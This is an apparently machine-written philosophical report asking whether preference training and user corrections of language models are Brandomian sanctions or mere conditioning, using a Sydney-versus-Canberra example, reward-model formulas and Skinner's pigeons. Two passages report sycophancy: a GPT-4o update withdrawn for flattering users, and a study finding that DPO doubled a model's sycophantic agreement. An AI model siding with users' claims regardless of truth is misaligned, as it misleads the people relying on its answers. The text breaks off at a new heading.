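# Preference Training and User Correction as Sanctions on Language Models

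## What are preference training, user correction and scorekeeping?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before releasing a model, its developer usually adjusts it using judgments about which of several answers is better, which is called preference training. After the release, users often tell the model that an answer is wrong, which is user correction. Both resemble how people respond when someone gets a fact wrong, and the American philosopher Robert Brandom has a detailed theory of such responses. He holds that a speaker who makes a claim becomes responsible for it to her listeners, who keep track of what she has committed herself to and what she is entitled to say. He calls this scorekeeping. It is an open question whether preference judgments and user corrections have a place in such a practice or only change what a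 model is likely to output, much as food changes how often a rat presses a lever.

Suppose that during training someone asks a model what the capital of Australia is, and the model outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia." A rater, a person paid to compare or score outputs, sees this answer beside one that names Canberra and rates the Sydney answer lower. Training makes the error rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Some months after the model's release, a user asks the same question, gets Sydney again, and types that the capital is Canberra. The model outputs an apology and names Canberra.

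It is unclear whether either the rater or the user held the model responsible for a false claim. The rater's mark helped change the model permanently, but the rater never spoke to the model and may not have thought of it as having claimed anything. The user corrected the model in the words she would have used to a friend, but her correction had no effect beyond the conversation.

### The same sentence from a person

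Suppose instead that a person, Anna, tells Ben and Carla at dinner that Sydney is the capital of Australia. According to Brandom's *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), she has committed herself to something and made herself answerable for it. To understand her, Ben and Carla need to know what she has committed herself to, what would give her a right to it, and what is incompatible with it.

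Her commitment entails others. Sydney is on the coast, so Anna is now committed to the capital of Australia being on the coast, whether or not she has thought about it. Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, calls this kind of inference commitment-preserving, and he holds that an assertion without such consequences would be idle. Other inferences preserve only entitlement, the right to make a claim. If Anna is entitled to say that Sydney is the capital, she is also entitled, other things being equal, to say that the Australian parliament sits there, because most capitals house the national parliament. She is not committed to saying so, because some capitals don't. Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, but the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. "Canberra is the capital of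 Australia" is incompatible with what Anna said, provided that Australia has only one capital.

Each listener uses these relations to update the score. When Anna makes a claim, a listener adds it to the list of her commitments, along with whatever the listener thinks follows from it. The listener then adds the claims to which Anna has gained a right, and removes her right to any that conflict with her commitments. Suppose Anna said over the starter that Canberra was the capital, but has forgotten and now makes a claim that conflicts with it. She is entitled to neither claim, but Brandom insists that she remains committed to both, just as a person can make two promises that she cannot keep together.

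He counts this as an advantage over theories that explain the content of a belief by its causes and effects, which struggle to make sense of a person with two beliefs that would cause incompatible behaviour. The point also applies to language models, since a model may well output Sydney for one wording of a question and Canberra for another. An engineer would record two probabilities, but someone who kept score on the model as they would on a speaker would have to record two commitments and no right to either.

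Listeners normally treat a speaker as entitled to what she asserts. Ben repeats what Anna said without first asking her for evidence. Her assertion licenses him to repeat it and to refer anyone who asks for his grounds back to her. In return, she owes a justification if somebody challenges her suitably. In Brandom's scheme, the typical challenge is to assert an incompatible claim to which the challenger has at least a provisional right. Carla challenges Anna by saying, "It's Canberra," and need not add that Anna is wrong.

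According to MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, the challenge has taken away Anna's default entitlement. She can win it back by giving a reason or by deferring to someone else ("my geography teacher told us"). She can also disavow the claim, which removes it and its consequences from her list. If she does none of these things, Brandom says, she loses the authority she claimed in speaking, and others may no longer rely on her word for it. That loss may count as a sanction that involves neither blows nor rewards.

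MacFarlane pictures the score as a list of a player's commitments, with a star beside each one she is entitled to. Each player keeps their own score, and there is no master list. Suppose Ben also believes that Sydney is the capital, remembers that it hosted the 2000 Olympics, and thinks Carla is hopeless at capitals. Carla grew up in Canberra and knows nothing about sport. Anna shrugged when Carla challenged her. Ben and Carla might now score Anna as follows.

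| Claim | Ben's score for Anna | Carla's score for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | committed and entitled | committed, not entitled |
| The capital of Australia hosted the 2000 Olympics | committed and entitled | not on the list |
| The Australian parliament sits in Sydney | entitled, not committed | neither |

Neither of them has made a scorekeeping mistake. Ben does not think Carla was in a position to challenge anyone, so Anna keeps her star. Each listener uses their own beliefs to work out Anna's commitments, so the Olympics appear on only one list.

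MacFarlane concludes from this that, in the game as Brandom describes it, a player loses standing for being committed to something without being entitled to it, regardless of how she arrived at the commitment. Anna may have reasoned from a map, guessed, or picked the sentence up from a film, and her score would be the same. MacFarlane means this as a criticism, since it leaves the game with rules for keeping score but none for inferring as such. But if his reading is right, the peculiar way a language model arrives at "Sydney" is not by itself a reason to exclude the model as a player.

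Brandom does have a test that excludes some talkers from scorekeeping. He compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it has claimed nothing, because its squawk does not commit it to anything further and nobody can sensibly ask it for grounds. A parrot that had learned to squawk "Canberra" in return for seeds would be right more often than Anna but would have no score. Language models are a harder case, since a user who asks for grounds will get a paragraph of them. Most of the dispute is over whether producing that paragraph amounts to giving reasons.

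### Being taken to be right and being right

The entries in the table are normative attitudes. Ben treats Anna as entitled, while Carla treats her as not entitled. Whether Anna really is entitled, or correct, is her normative status, which can easily differ from how others treat her. If Carla had stayed at home, everyone present would have treated Anna as right, but she would still have been wrong because the capital is Canberra.

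Brandom needs both the notion of a move being appropriate and the notion of its being treated as appropriate. In *Making It Explicit*, his main book, he traces norms back to attitudes, that is, to people's taking or treating moves as appropriate or inappropriate in practice. But he cannot let a move be appropriate just because somebody, or even everybody present, treats it so, because then a misinformed group could not be wrong if its members all agreed.

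The distinction between attitude and status applies directly to ratings, because a rater's mark is at most a sign of an attitude. A rater who shared Ben's belief would mark the Canberra answer down, and training would pass on that preference as efficiently as the correct one. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, bring attitude and status closer together. They argue that Brandom's semantics suits language models better than its rivals do, and they propose a consensus theory of truth for the models, grounded partly in training on human ratings. Such a theory has to account for a panel of raters who all believe the capital is Sydney. If consensus is no more than the raters' agreement, their shared mistake becomes a truth for the model, and a user who later types "Canberra" is in error. That seems a serious problem for the theory, and a reason to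 keep attitude and status apart when asking what feedback does.

### From raw text to conversation

Most developers publish only part of how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. It released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of developing its Olmo 3 family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), which makes Olmo 3 a convenient guide to those stages.

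Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The Olmo 3 models learned to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and other text, followed by smaller amounts of mathematics, code and long documents. For the largest model this took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took roughly nine. Plenty of human judgment goes into pretraining indirectly, through the people who wrote the text and the engineers who decided what to keep and what to repeat. Such a collection will include quizzes and confused forum posts that call Sydney the capital of Australia, and the model learns to predict those sentences like any others. At this stage, no one's verdict on the model's own answers changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

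Next comes instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. OpenAI describes its examples as ideal responses written by humans, in a passage that Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Olmo 3 used many synthetic examples, written by other models. Human judgment enters at this stage as demonstration. An example that names Canberra shows the model a good answer, but the person who wrote it was not reacting to anything the model had written.

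Reaction begins with preference training, the stage that involves the rater in the Sydney case. Many developers, including the Olmo team, then add a further round of reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well.

Then the developer releases the model and its weights stop changing. When a user corrects the model by typing that Australia's capital is Canberra, her sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next output. This is enough to produce an apology and a better answer, but the weights are still the same when the next person asks about Australia.

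Users do have one way to influence training, which complicates the case. Many chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. OpenAI disclosed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had included an additional reward signal based on users' clicks on these buttons. The company withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, and it named the new signal as one of several changes that may have contributed. A user who reads "Sydney" can therefore type a correction, which the model processes without any change to its weights, or click a button, which doesn't affect the conversation but may help shape a later version of the model.

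### Who or what gives the verdict

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard sequence. An instruction-tuned model generates several answers to each question, and people rank or compare them. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the instruction-tuned model. In commercial practice, developers usually repeat the cycle, collecting more comparisons and refitting the reward model.

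In the Sydney case, the rater's mark affects the language model only through the reward model, which goes on to score many answers that no rater sees. A comparison that records only which answer the rater preferred may also hide how strongly the rater felt, because a preference for "Canberra" over "Sydney" is recorded in the same way as a preference for a graceful sentence over a clumsy one.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, the developer trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". This makes the Sydney answer less likely relative to the Canberra answer. DPO does not use a separate reward model.

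RLHF and DPO differ in how a verdict gets into the weights, but with either method the verdict need not come from a person. In the early 2020s it nearly always did. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that people were then the only source of feedback reliable enough to train reward models, and that this changed as the models improved. A language model can do the grading instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such method in its account of an early "constitution", a set of written principles. The model first learned to criticise and revise its own answers using the principles, then went through reinforcement learning on preferences that an AI had expressed by applying them. Human judgment shaped those preferences through the wording of the principles.

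Another substitute is an automatic check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule replaces the reward model, so nobody judges the answers once somebody has written the answer key. The rule might test whether a sum is correct or whether an answer keeps to a word limit. For a question about the capital of Australia, it could look for the word "Canberra".

Current models mix these sources, and people supply less of the feedback than the name RLHF suggests. Olmo 3 goes through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mostly automatic checks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks its DPO data down into 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, 10,000 pairs of longer conversations, and another 125,000 pairs that had no judge. For this last group, the developers took the "chosen" answer from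 a large model and the "rejected" answer from a much smaller one of the same family, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would be better. If the small model had correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital and the large one had said Sydney, the pair would have counted in favour of Sydney. Both answers came from models other than the one in training, so the label "rejected" was not a judgement of anything Olmo 3 had output.

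The same paper found that the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model sides with the user's claim, more than doubled in the smaller Olmo 3 model after DPO and stayed high through the later reinforcement learning. The rater's and the user's parts in the Sydney case are therefore not independent. How readily a model accepts a user's correction, whether the correct "Canberra" or the incorrect "Perth", depends partly on the preferences used in its training.

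DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has gone further in replacing human raters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based checks and test cases for tasks whose results are easy to verify. For other tasks, the company replaced the conventional reward model, which reduces an answer to one number, with written scoring criteria called rubrics. The model in training applies the rubrics itself, learning to grade and to answer together with only a small amount of human annotation. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models this way, then used distillation to train the final model to match their outputs. A low grade for "Sydney" might therefore have changed a specialist model that the public never uses.

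More developers are using rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but cautions that developers often only partly document these practices. Developers often skip preference training for reasoning problems with checkable answers and for agents that carry out tasks, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training.

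Human raters still take part, however. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists preference data for use in reinforcement learning. The company combines this data with its constitution, now about 20,000 words long, which it uses in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*. The rater who marks "Sydney" down is therefore still a realistic example. But an argument based on what she thinks or intends covers only the part of training that involves raters like her. It does not apply to a pair of responses that nobody judged, and whether it extends to an AI grader depends on whether such a grader can have a normative attitude.

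When Carla challenges Anna, the same person makes the claim, hears the challenge, loses her authority if she cannot answer, and speaks more carefully at the next dinner. In the Sydney case, these roles are split. The rater's mark changes weights that the developer has yet to release, and sometimes the rater is marking another model's answer. The user corrects a model that nobody is training any longer. The developer chose the raters, the rubrics and the release date, but neither the rater nor the user is addressing the developer. Asking whether feedback holds a model responsible therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a low rating or a typed "Canberra" is a sanction, meaning a response that treats the answer as incorrect under a norm, or merely a cause of different answers. The second is whom the sanction falls on, if it is one.

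## What makes a reaction to someone's words a sanction?

When Anna says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, Ben might yawn, Carla might say "It's Canberra," and someone in the kitchen might drop a tray. Any of these could make Anna less likely to repeat the claim, but only Carla's reply treats it as incorrect. Brandom wants to explain correctness in terms of people treating things as correct or incorrect, so he has to explain this difference without relying on the notion of correctness. He tries to do this in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), which *Brandom on the sources of normativity* ranks among the most unsatisfactory parts of the book.

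### Why norms cannot all be explicit rules

Brandom denies that all norms could be rules that people can state, though he accepts that some are, such as the rules of chess. This complicates the obvious explanation of an incorrect use of a word, which is that it breaks a rule. He takes his reason from Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher who asked in his later work what it is to follow a rule.

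Suppose the norm for "green" is the rule "Apply 'green' to green things." A learner has to understand this rule before applying it, and may misunderstand it. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, gives the example of someone who takes it to cover green things until tomorrow and blue things from then on. To correct him using only rules, a teacher would need a second rule for interpreting the first. He could misread that one too and need a third, and so on without end. If every norm were an explicit rule, nobody could ever apply one.

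Brandom concludes that following an explicit rule depends on an ability to apply it correctly without consulting another rule. He calls norms that people follow in this way implicit in practice. For example, children speak grammatically years before they can state any rules of grammar, and many adults never learn to state them. This step is not very controversial. Hattiangadi rejects much of what Brandom builds on it, but she agrees that anyone who explains language by rules must treat the rules as implicit to avoid the regress.

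### Why norms are not just regularities

Brandom argues that an implicit norm cannot simply be the pattern in what people do, because what they do always fits more than one pattern. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add two and who writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004. The pupil has broken the pattern "add two" but followed the pattern "add two up to 1000 and four after that", and both fit everything he wrote before 1004. We cannot tell from those earlier answers which pattern he ought to have continued. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of redrawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants, because an observer can always choose a pattern that makes the pupil's next answer count as regular.

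Dispositions pick out one pattern from the many, because they include what the pupil would do as well as what he has done, but they cannot make his answer wrong. If he was disposed all along to write 1004, then 1004 is right by that standard. A person who is right to do whatever he is disposed to do cannot make a mistake, and Brandom says that the distinction between right and wrong then disappears. Likewise, an engineer can measure how likely a language model is to output "Sydney", but that probability cannot show that "Sydney" is an error.

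Brandom therefore needs something people do that goes beyond behaving regularly but doesn't require stating a rule. He finds it in how they respond to each other's behaviour.

### The hut and the leaf

Brandom's example is a tribe whose members may enter a certain hut only if they display a leaf from a certain kind of tree. When someone goes in without a leaf, the others beat him with sticks. Brandom counts the beating as a practical way of treating the entry as incorrect, so it expresses a normative attitude even though nobody in the tribe could say "incorrect". The beating is an external sanction because an outsider could describe it in full without any normative words, as blows that follow an entry without a leaf.

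In Brandom's next version of the example, the tribe treats the intruder as having lost the right to attend its weekly festival instead of beating him. This is an internal sanction. It consists in a change in what the intruder may do, so an outsider cannot say what it is without a word like "right" or "may". If he goes to the festival anyway, the others might beat him for that, in which case the ban is still backed by violence. But they might instead withdraw some further permission. Brandom sees no need for the series to end in a beating, and every sanction in it could be internal.

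An internal sanction need not change behavior, and mildness alone doesn't make a sanction internal. If the sanction for entering the hut is losing the right to attend festivals, a man who loathes festivals still loses that right, but he may go on entering the hut as often as before, whereas a beating might have kept him out.

Later in the book, Brandom applies both kinds of sanction to language. In a passage Hattiangadi quotes, he says that to treat someone as committed or entitled is, to begin with, to be ready to impose sanctions. The punishment may be pain, or it may be a change in what the person is committed or entitled to, which only normative terms can describe. Carla's challenge at the dinner is the same kind of sanction as the festival ban, because Anna could lose a right as a result.

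### Punishing the wrong person

Suppose a guard beats a woman for entering because he cannot see in the dark that she is carrying the right leaf, while a man without a leaf slips in behind her. If punishment determined which entries were incorrect, only hers would be.

Brandom raises this kind of difficulty himself, and also points out that the guard's beatings are themselves behaviour, so they fit as many patterns as the pupil's sums did. They fit "show a leaf from this kind of tree", but also "show a leaf from this kind until the next rains, and from another kind afterwards". A theory that replaces regularities in what people do with regularities in what they punish therefore has the same problem with the punishments.

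Brandom answers that people can sanction correctly or incorrectly. The man's entry was wrong because he deserved a beating, whether or not he got one. The guard was wrong to beat the woman, so others may sanction the guard, and somebody may assess their reaction in turn. Brandom's explanation of an incorrect entry therefore uses the word "correct", since it defines such an entry as one that it would be correct to punish. He accepts this. He claims that normative statuses depend on people's attitudes to one another and that one can describe this dependence in detail, but he does not claim to translate talk of norms into talk of behaviour.

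People in conversation often assess each other's assessments. Reinikainen points out in *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* that when a scorekeeper judges who is entitled to what, other scorekeepers can evaluate that judgment. If Carla had said "It's Perth," Ben could have asked what gave her the right to say so. Her reply would still have been a sanction, just as a wrongful arrest is still an arrest. Some claims are so widely accepted that everyone is entitled to them by default, and anyone who challenges one has to justify the challenge.

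How wrong the assessors can be depends on the norm. Reinikainen distinguishes norms that a whole community can misapply from norms that it cannot, such as those for greetings. If everyone in a village treats a raised hand as the proper greeting, then it is the proper greeting there. The leaf requirement looks similar, since the tribe could hardly discover that it had been wrong all along to require a leaf, although it could discover that it had been accepting leaves from the wrong tree. Norms for making claims are different, because everyone at a table, or in a country, can be wrong about where the Australian parliament sits.

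Brandom allows for this kind of error within each scorekeeper's own point of view. A scorekeeper keeps two lists for every speaker, one of the commitments the speaker acknowledges and one of those she has really undertaken, given the facts as the scorekeeper sees them. Every scorekeeper therefore distinguishes being right from being taken to be right. Reinikainen objects that this shows only that the two differ, not what settles who is right. He argues that to explain this, Brandom needs the further thesis that the world itself has a conceptual structure. This report needs only the weaker result that someone who sanctions a claim can be mistaken even if everyone agrees with her.

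### Could sanctions create norms from nothing?

Critics have mostly attacked the idea that a tribe like this could have norms before it had language. Brandom says its members need only reliable dispositions to respond differently to different things, not mysterious abilities. Hattiangadi argues that this starting point leaves him with one or the other of the two problems he set out to avoid.

In Hattiangadi's example, John points at something and says "That's red," and Emma attributes commitments to him. Since neither of them can yet think in concepts, this can only mean that Emma becomes disposed to punish John in some circumstances and not in others. Emma later punishes John, and Hattiangadi asks which commitment he has violated. It might be the commitment to say "That's not blue" or to say "That's not grue". "Grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, applies to things examined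 before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Emma's dispositions cannot determine which commitment it was, because Brandom himself denies that a set of responses reinforces any single regularity.

The choice is clear if Emma can instead think that John has committed himself to its not being blue, but then she already has the concepts that the story was meant to explain. She must also apply them correctly, and if that means grasping a rule, the regress begins again. Hattiangadi concludes that Brandom's account is a sophisticated version of the view that dispositions determine correctness, and is inadequate by his own standards. She thinks he dismissed dispositions too quickly, so she advises accepting them as the foundation and looking for a better defence of them.

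Hattiangadi considers several replies Brandom could make. One is that creatures like Emma detect which acts are incorrect. But then the acts would be incorrect before anyone had an attitude to them, whereas Brandom holds that people make their norms. Another is that we supply the tribe's norms when we interpret its members as following one rule rather than another. That would make our explicit talk of norms a condition of their implicit practice, although Brandom says that the implicit practice comes first. A third is that he takes norms for granted and never meant to explain them. Hattiangadi allows that most of the book fits this reading, but it doesn't fit his stated aim of meeting Wittgenstein's challenge.

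In *Who Makes the Rules Around Here?* (1997), Gideon Rosen attacked Brandom's order of explanation. According to Hattiangadi's summary, Rosen argues that it makes no sense to say that an act is correct because people first take it to be correct. Money seems to be a counterexample, since notes are money only because people take them to be. But Hattiangadi points out that an account of money can assume that people already have thoughts with definite contents. Brandom cannot assume this, because he is trying to explain how thoughts come to have contents at all.

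Brandom keeps the idea in his published reply to his critics that year. He writes that before our ancestors could talk, they could treat each other's performances as correct or incorrect by sanctioning them, for instance with sticks. This is a disappointing answer to Rosen because it restates the claim in dispute.

Others have defended Brandom with more argument. Kiesselbach, in *Constructing Commitment*, denies that there is a dilemma. He accepts that practical attitudes are dispositions that can be described without normative words, but argues that they can contribute to their own appropriateness or inappropriateness, so the account may use normative terms without being viciously circular. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, answers Hattiangadi by appealing to a correct understanding of sanctions and an expressivist reading of Brandom. Expressivism about a word is the view that it is used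 to express something other than a description. In his 2018 lectures Brandom endorses such a view of normative words, which he traces to Wilfrid Sellars. On this view, normative words make explicit what people are doing when they talk and reason, rather than describing another kind of fact. Saying that the tribe treats an entry as incorrect would then not report a further fact about the beating, so it may be a mistake to demand that such a fact be found among the tribe's dispositions.

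Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, also finds a reading that escapes both reductionism and circularity, but only by correcting Brandom's general account of what he is doing. The need for this correction suggests that the critics were right about the theory as Brandom presents it, even if the same book contains a better one.

### Norms from the pressure to conform

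The American philosopher John Haugeland gave a simpler account in *Heidegger on Being a Person* (1982), and Hattiangadi notes that Brandom's thought experiment builds on it. Haugeland imagines creatures that tend to imitate their neighbours and to suppress behaviour that departs from the common pattern. Over time, their behaviour forms clusters, which Haugeland calls norms because the creatures' censoriousness produces and maintains them. The explanation doesn't require anyone to attribute a status to anyone, and it doesn't use the word "correct".

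This account avoids Brandom's circle and seems to fit greetings and table manners. It works much less well for claims, because it implies that a misinformed community could never be wrong as long as all its members conformed. Gerrymandering also remains a problem, because one can describe any past behaviour as conforming to many different patterns.

The two accounts lead to different views of feedback to language models. If pressure towards what a community does were enough for a norm, training a model towards answers people accept would look much like bringing it under a norm. But Haugeland's creatures also put pressure on each other, and a model that only receives feedback puts no pressure on anyone. On Brandom's account, even mutual pressure is not enough. Somebody must treat the answer as incorrect, and it must be possible for them to be wrong about that.

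We don't need to settle the dispute about origins here, because human raters and users already speak a language. A user who types "Canberra" can think that the model's answer is false, so she is not in Emma's position, though an automatic grader might be. Hattiangadi's argument still has a practical lesson for people with language, which is that a punishment alone does not show what it was for.

### Four tests

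The following four tests for telling sanctions from other reactions are reconstructed from Brandom's account and the debate over it, because he gives no checklist himself.

1. Does the one who reacts apply a norm, or only voice a liking?
2. Does the consequence change a status, or only future behaviour?
3. Does it fall on the one who made the claim?
4. Can that one contest it?

People can react in the same way whether they are applying a norm or expressing a like or dislike. Ben may groan at Anna's claim because it is false or because he is tired of hearing about Australia. The two cases differ in whether his groan could be mistaken. If Anna proves her claim, Ben ought to take back a groan at its falsehood, but he need not take back a groan of boredom. Similarly, the guard who beat the woman owes her an apology when she shows him the leaf, unless he beat her because he dislikes her, in which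 case the leaf was irrelevant. The guard need not be able to state the norm he applies, but he must treat some things as showing that he misapplied it.

For Brandom, a beating counts as a sanction even when it alters no one's rights, so a reaction that applies a norm but changes no status may still be an external sanction. If it applies no norm either, it is at most conditioning, like an electric shock that teaches a rat to avoid one arm of a maze. For claims, the stricter standard is that the reaction must also change a status, because a speaker who fails to answer a challenge loses a right to speak with authority on the point, even if she keeps saying "Sydney". Anna might stop saying it just because Ben's groans embarrass her, without anyone having challenged her entitlement.

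A tribe could also keep people out of the hut by beating their brothers. This might deter intruders very well, but the brothers have done nothing incorrect, and beating them is not a way of treating them as having entered without a leaf. Likewise, Anna made herself answerable for her claim by speaking, so a challenge to it has to address her right to make it. If Ben repeated the claim on her word, he may lose his right to it too, but only because his right depended on hers. If he had said nothing, scolding him in Anna's place would not challenge the claim.

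The fourth test comes from Brandom's later work on recognition, especially *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), his book on Hegel. He argues there that people can hold each other responsible only if each also grants the other authority. The hut example does not require this mutual authority, since the tribe can beat an intruder who has no say. The game of giving and asking for reasons comes closer to requiring it, because Anna can defend her claim against Carla's challenge.

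Rainey, in *Making It Problematic*, doubts that Brandom's account leaves enough room for dissent. He uses the British philosopher Michael Dummett's example of "Boche", an old insult for Germans. In a xenophobic community, speakers apply the word to anyone who is German and infer that he is cruel. A dissenter cannot simply deny that there are any Boche, because as the community uses the word, that would mean denying that there are any Germans. Brandom's advice is to state the inference openly and challenge it. Rainey replies that if understanding a word means accepting the inferences the group draws with it, the group will take her refusal to show that she doesn't understand it. She would then lose the standing she needs to dissent, even though she objects to the word because she understands it.

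Rainey seems to underestimate how much common ground remains. The dissenter and her neighbours still share the words "German" and "cruel", and she can introduce them to a German who is not cruel. They may not listen, but they have no good reason to say that she cannot speak. His objection does show that a speaker can contest a sanction at two levels. Anna can contest Carla's verdict by arguing that Sydney is the capital. She can also contest the norm behind it. If Carla says that a capital is by definition the seat of government, Anna can point to Amsterdam, which is a capital but not the seat of government. The fourth test requires at least that a speaker can contest the verdict. A practice that allowed this but let no one contest the norm would pass, but its members could not find out that they had been punishing the wrong things.

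## How does a rating change a model, and is that conditioning?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater's preference for "Canberra" over "Sydney" changes the reward model, whose scores then change the language model. A short formula describes each stage, and neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true.

### From a preference to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gives the usual formula for fitting a reward model. For a single comparison it is:

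loss = −ln σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here x is the question, a is the answer the rater preferred, b is the answer she rejected, and r is the reward model's score for an answer. The function σ turns any number d into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). In the formula, d is a's score minus b's, so equal scores give 0.5 and a much higher score for a gives nearly 1. This probability is the predicted chance that a rater will prefer a to b. The loss is its negative natural logarithm, which is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the rater's actual choice. The developer adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

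Suppose the reward model gives the Canberra answer 1.2 and the Sydney answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 0.69 chance that a rater will prefer Canberra. She does, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and her choice would change the reward model more.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team set it at the average score of the answers its own labellers had written. No score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If a rater has to choose between Sydney and Perth as the capital of Australia, training on her choice raises the score of one wrong answer relative to the other.

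### From a score to a way of answering

For the second stage, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective. The developer maximises the average, over questions and the model's own answers, of:

r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here y is an answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives it to question x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, usually the instruction-tuned one, gives it. The number β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those used to fit it, and because a model trained without the penalty may end up giving one high-scoring answer every time.

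The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.5. Canberra then gets 0.5 × e^2.4, about 5.51, and Sydney gets 0.5 × e^0.8, about 1.11. Dividing by their sum gives Canberra a probability of 83%. Calculating the objective for three models shows why the best one does not always answer Canberra.

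| How often the model answers "Canberra" | Average score | Penalty | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 83% | 1.07 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The 83% depends heavily on the penalty weight and the starting model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports runs with a penalty weight of 0.05, a tenth of the one in the example. With that weight, the best model would answer Sydney about once in nine million times, although real training might not get that far. If the starting model had answered Sydney 90% of the time, the best model under the original weight of 0.5 would answer Canberra only about 35% of the time.

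Training approaches the best model in small steps. The model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm typically compares that score with an estimate of the model's average score for the question. At the start of the example, the average is 0.8. Canberra scores above the average and becomes more likely, while Sydney scores below it and becomes less likely, even though its score is positive.

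Direct preference optimisation aims at the same kind of best model. Its push towards the chosen answer weakens as the model favours it more. In the example, the factor that scales the push falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.31 once the model answers Canberra 83% of the time.

### Cats, pigeons and ratings

The comparison with animal training goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied cats escaping from boxes. Thorndike (1911) wrote in *Animal Intelligence* that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. He called this the law of effect.

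B. F. Skinner turned this into an experimental method. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), he describes a hungry pigeon in a box with a plastic disc on the wall. When the pigeon pecks the disc, a tray of grain appears for about four seconds, and the pigeon then pecks more often. This is operant conditioning. Skinner calls a consequence reinforcing if it makes the behaviour it follows more probable, which he measures by how often the behaviour occurs. When he disconnects the tray, the pecking falls back to its original rate or lower, which he calls extinction.

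Reinforcement learning on a language model also starts with behaviour. The model produces "Sydney" and a score follows. Direct preference optimisation does not always start this way, because the answers in a pair may come from other models, as they did for Olmo 3. In that case the model being trained did not produce the behaviour being judged, so the process is not operant conditioning in Skinner's sense, although it changes the same probabilities.

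A score above the average is a reinforcing consequence by Skinner's definition, because it makes the answer more probable. Unlike a reward in animal conditioning, however, it doesn't have to come soon after the behavior. Thorndike considers four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. He expects the cat to learn fastest with the first box and almost certainly never to learn with the last. A rating can arrive a month after the answer and work just as well, because the developer has recorded which answer it belongs to.

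The two differ most in extinction. It can be very slow in pigeons. One had been getting grain for every 900 pecks, and after Skinner disconnected the tray, it pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours. But a deployed model's behaviour does not extinguish at all, because its weights stop changing when the scores stop. *Two notions of a goal* similarly notes that a system with a training cut-off learns and acts at separate times, whereas people do both at once. Something like extinction would occur if the developer kept training but scored both answers equally. The formula for the best model then gives back the starting probabilities, so the probability of "Canberra" would return to 50%. The drift penalty would cause this, whereas a pigeon stops pecking without any penalty.

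Reinforcement learning from ratings is similar enough to operant conditioning to share the name. Two further differences may matter more, because they concern what the learner contributes.

### Does the model receive the reward?

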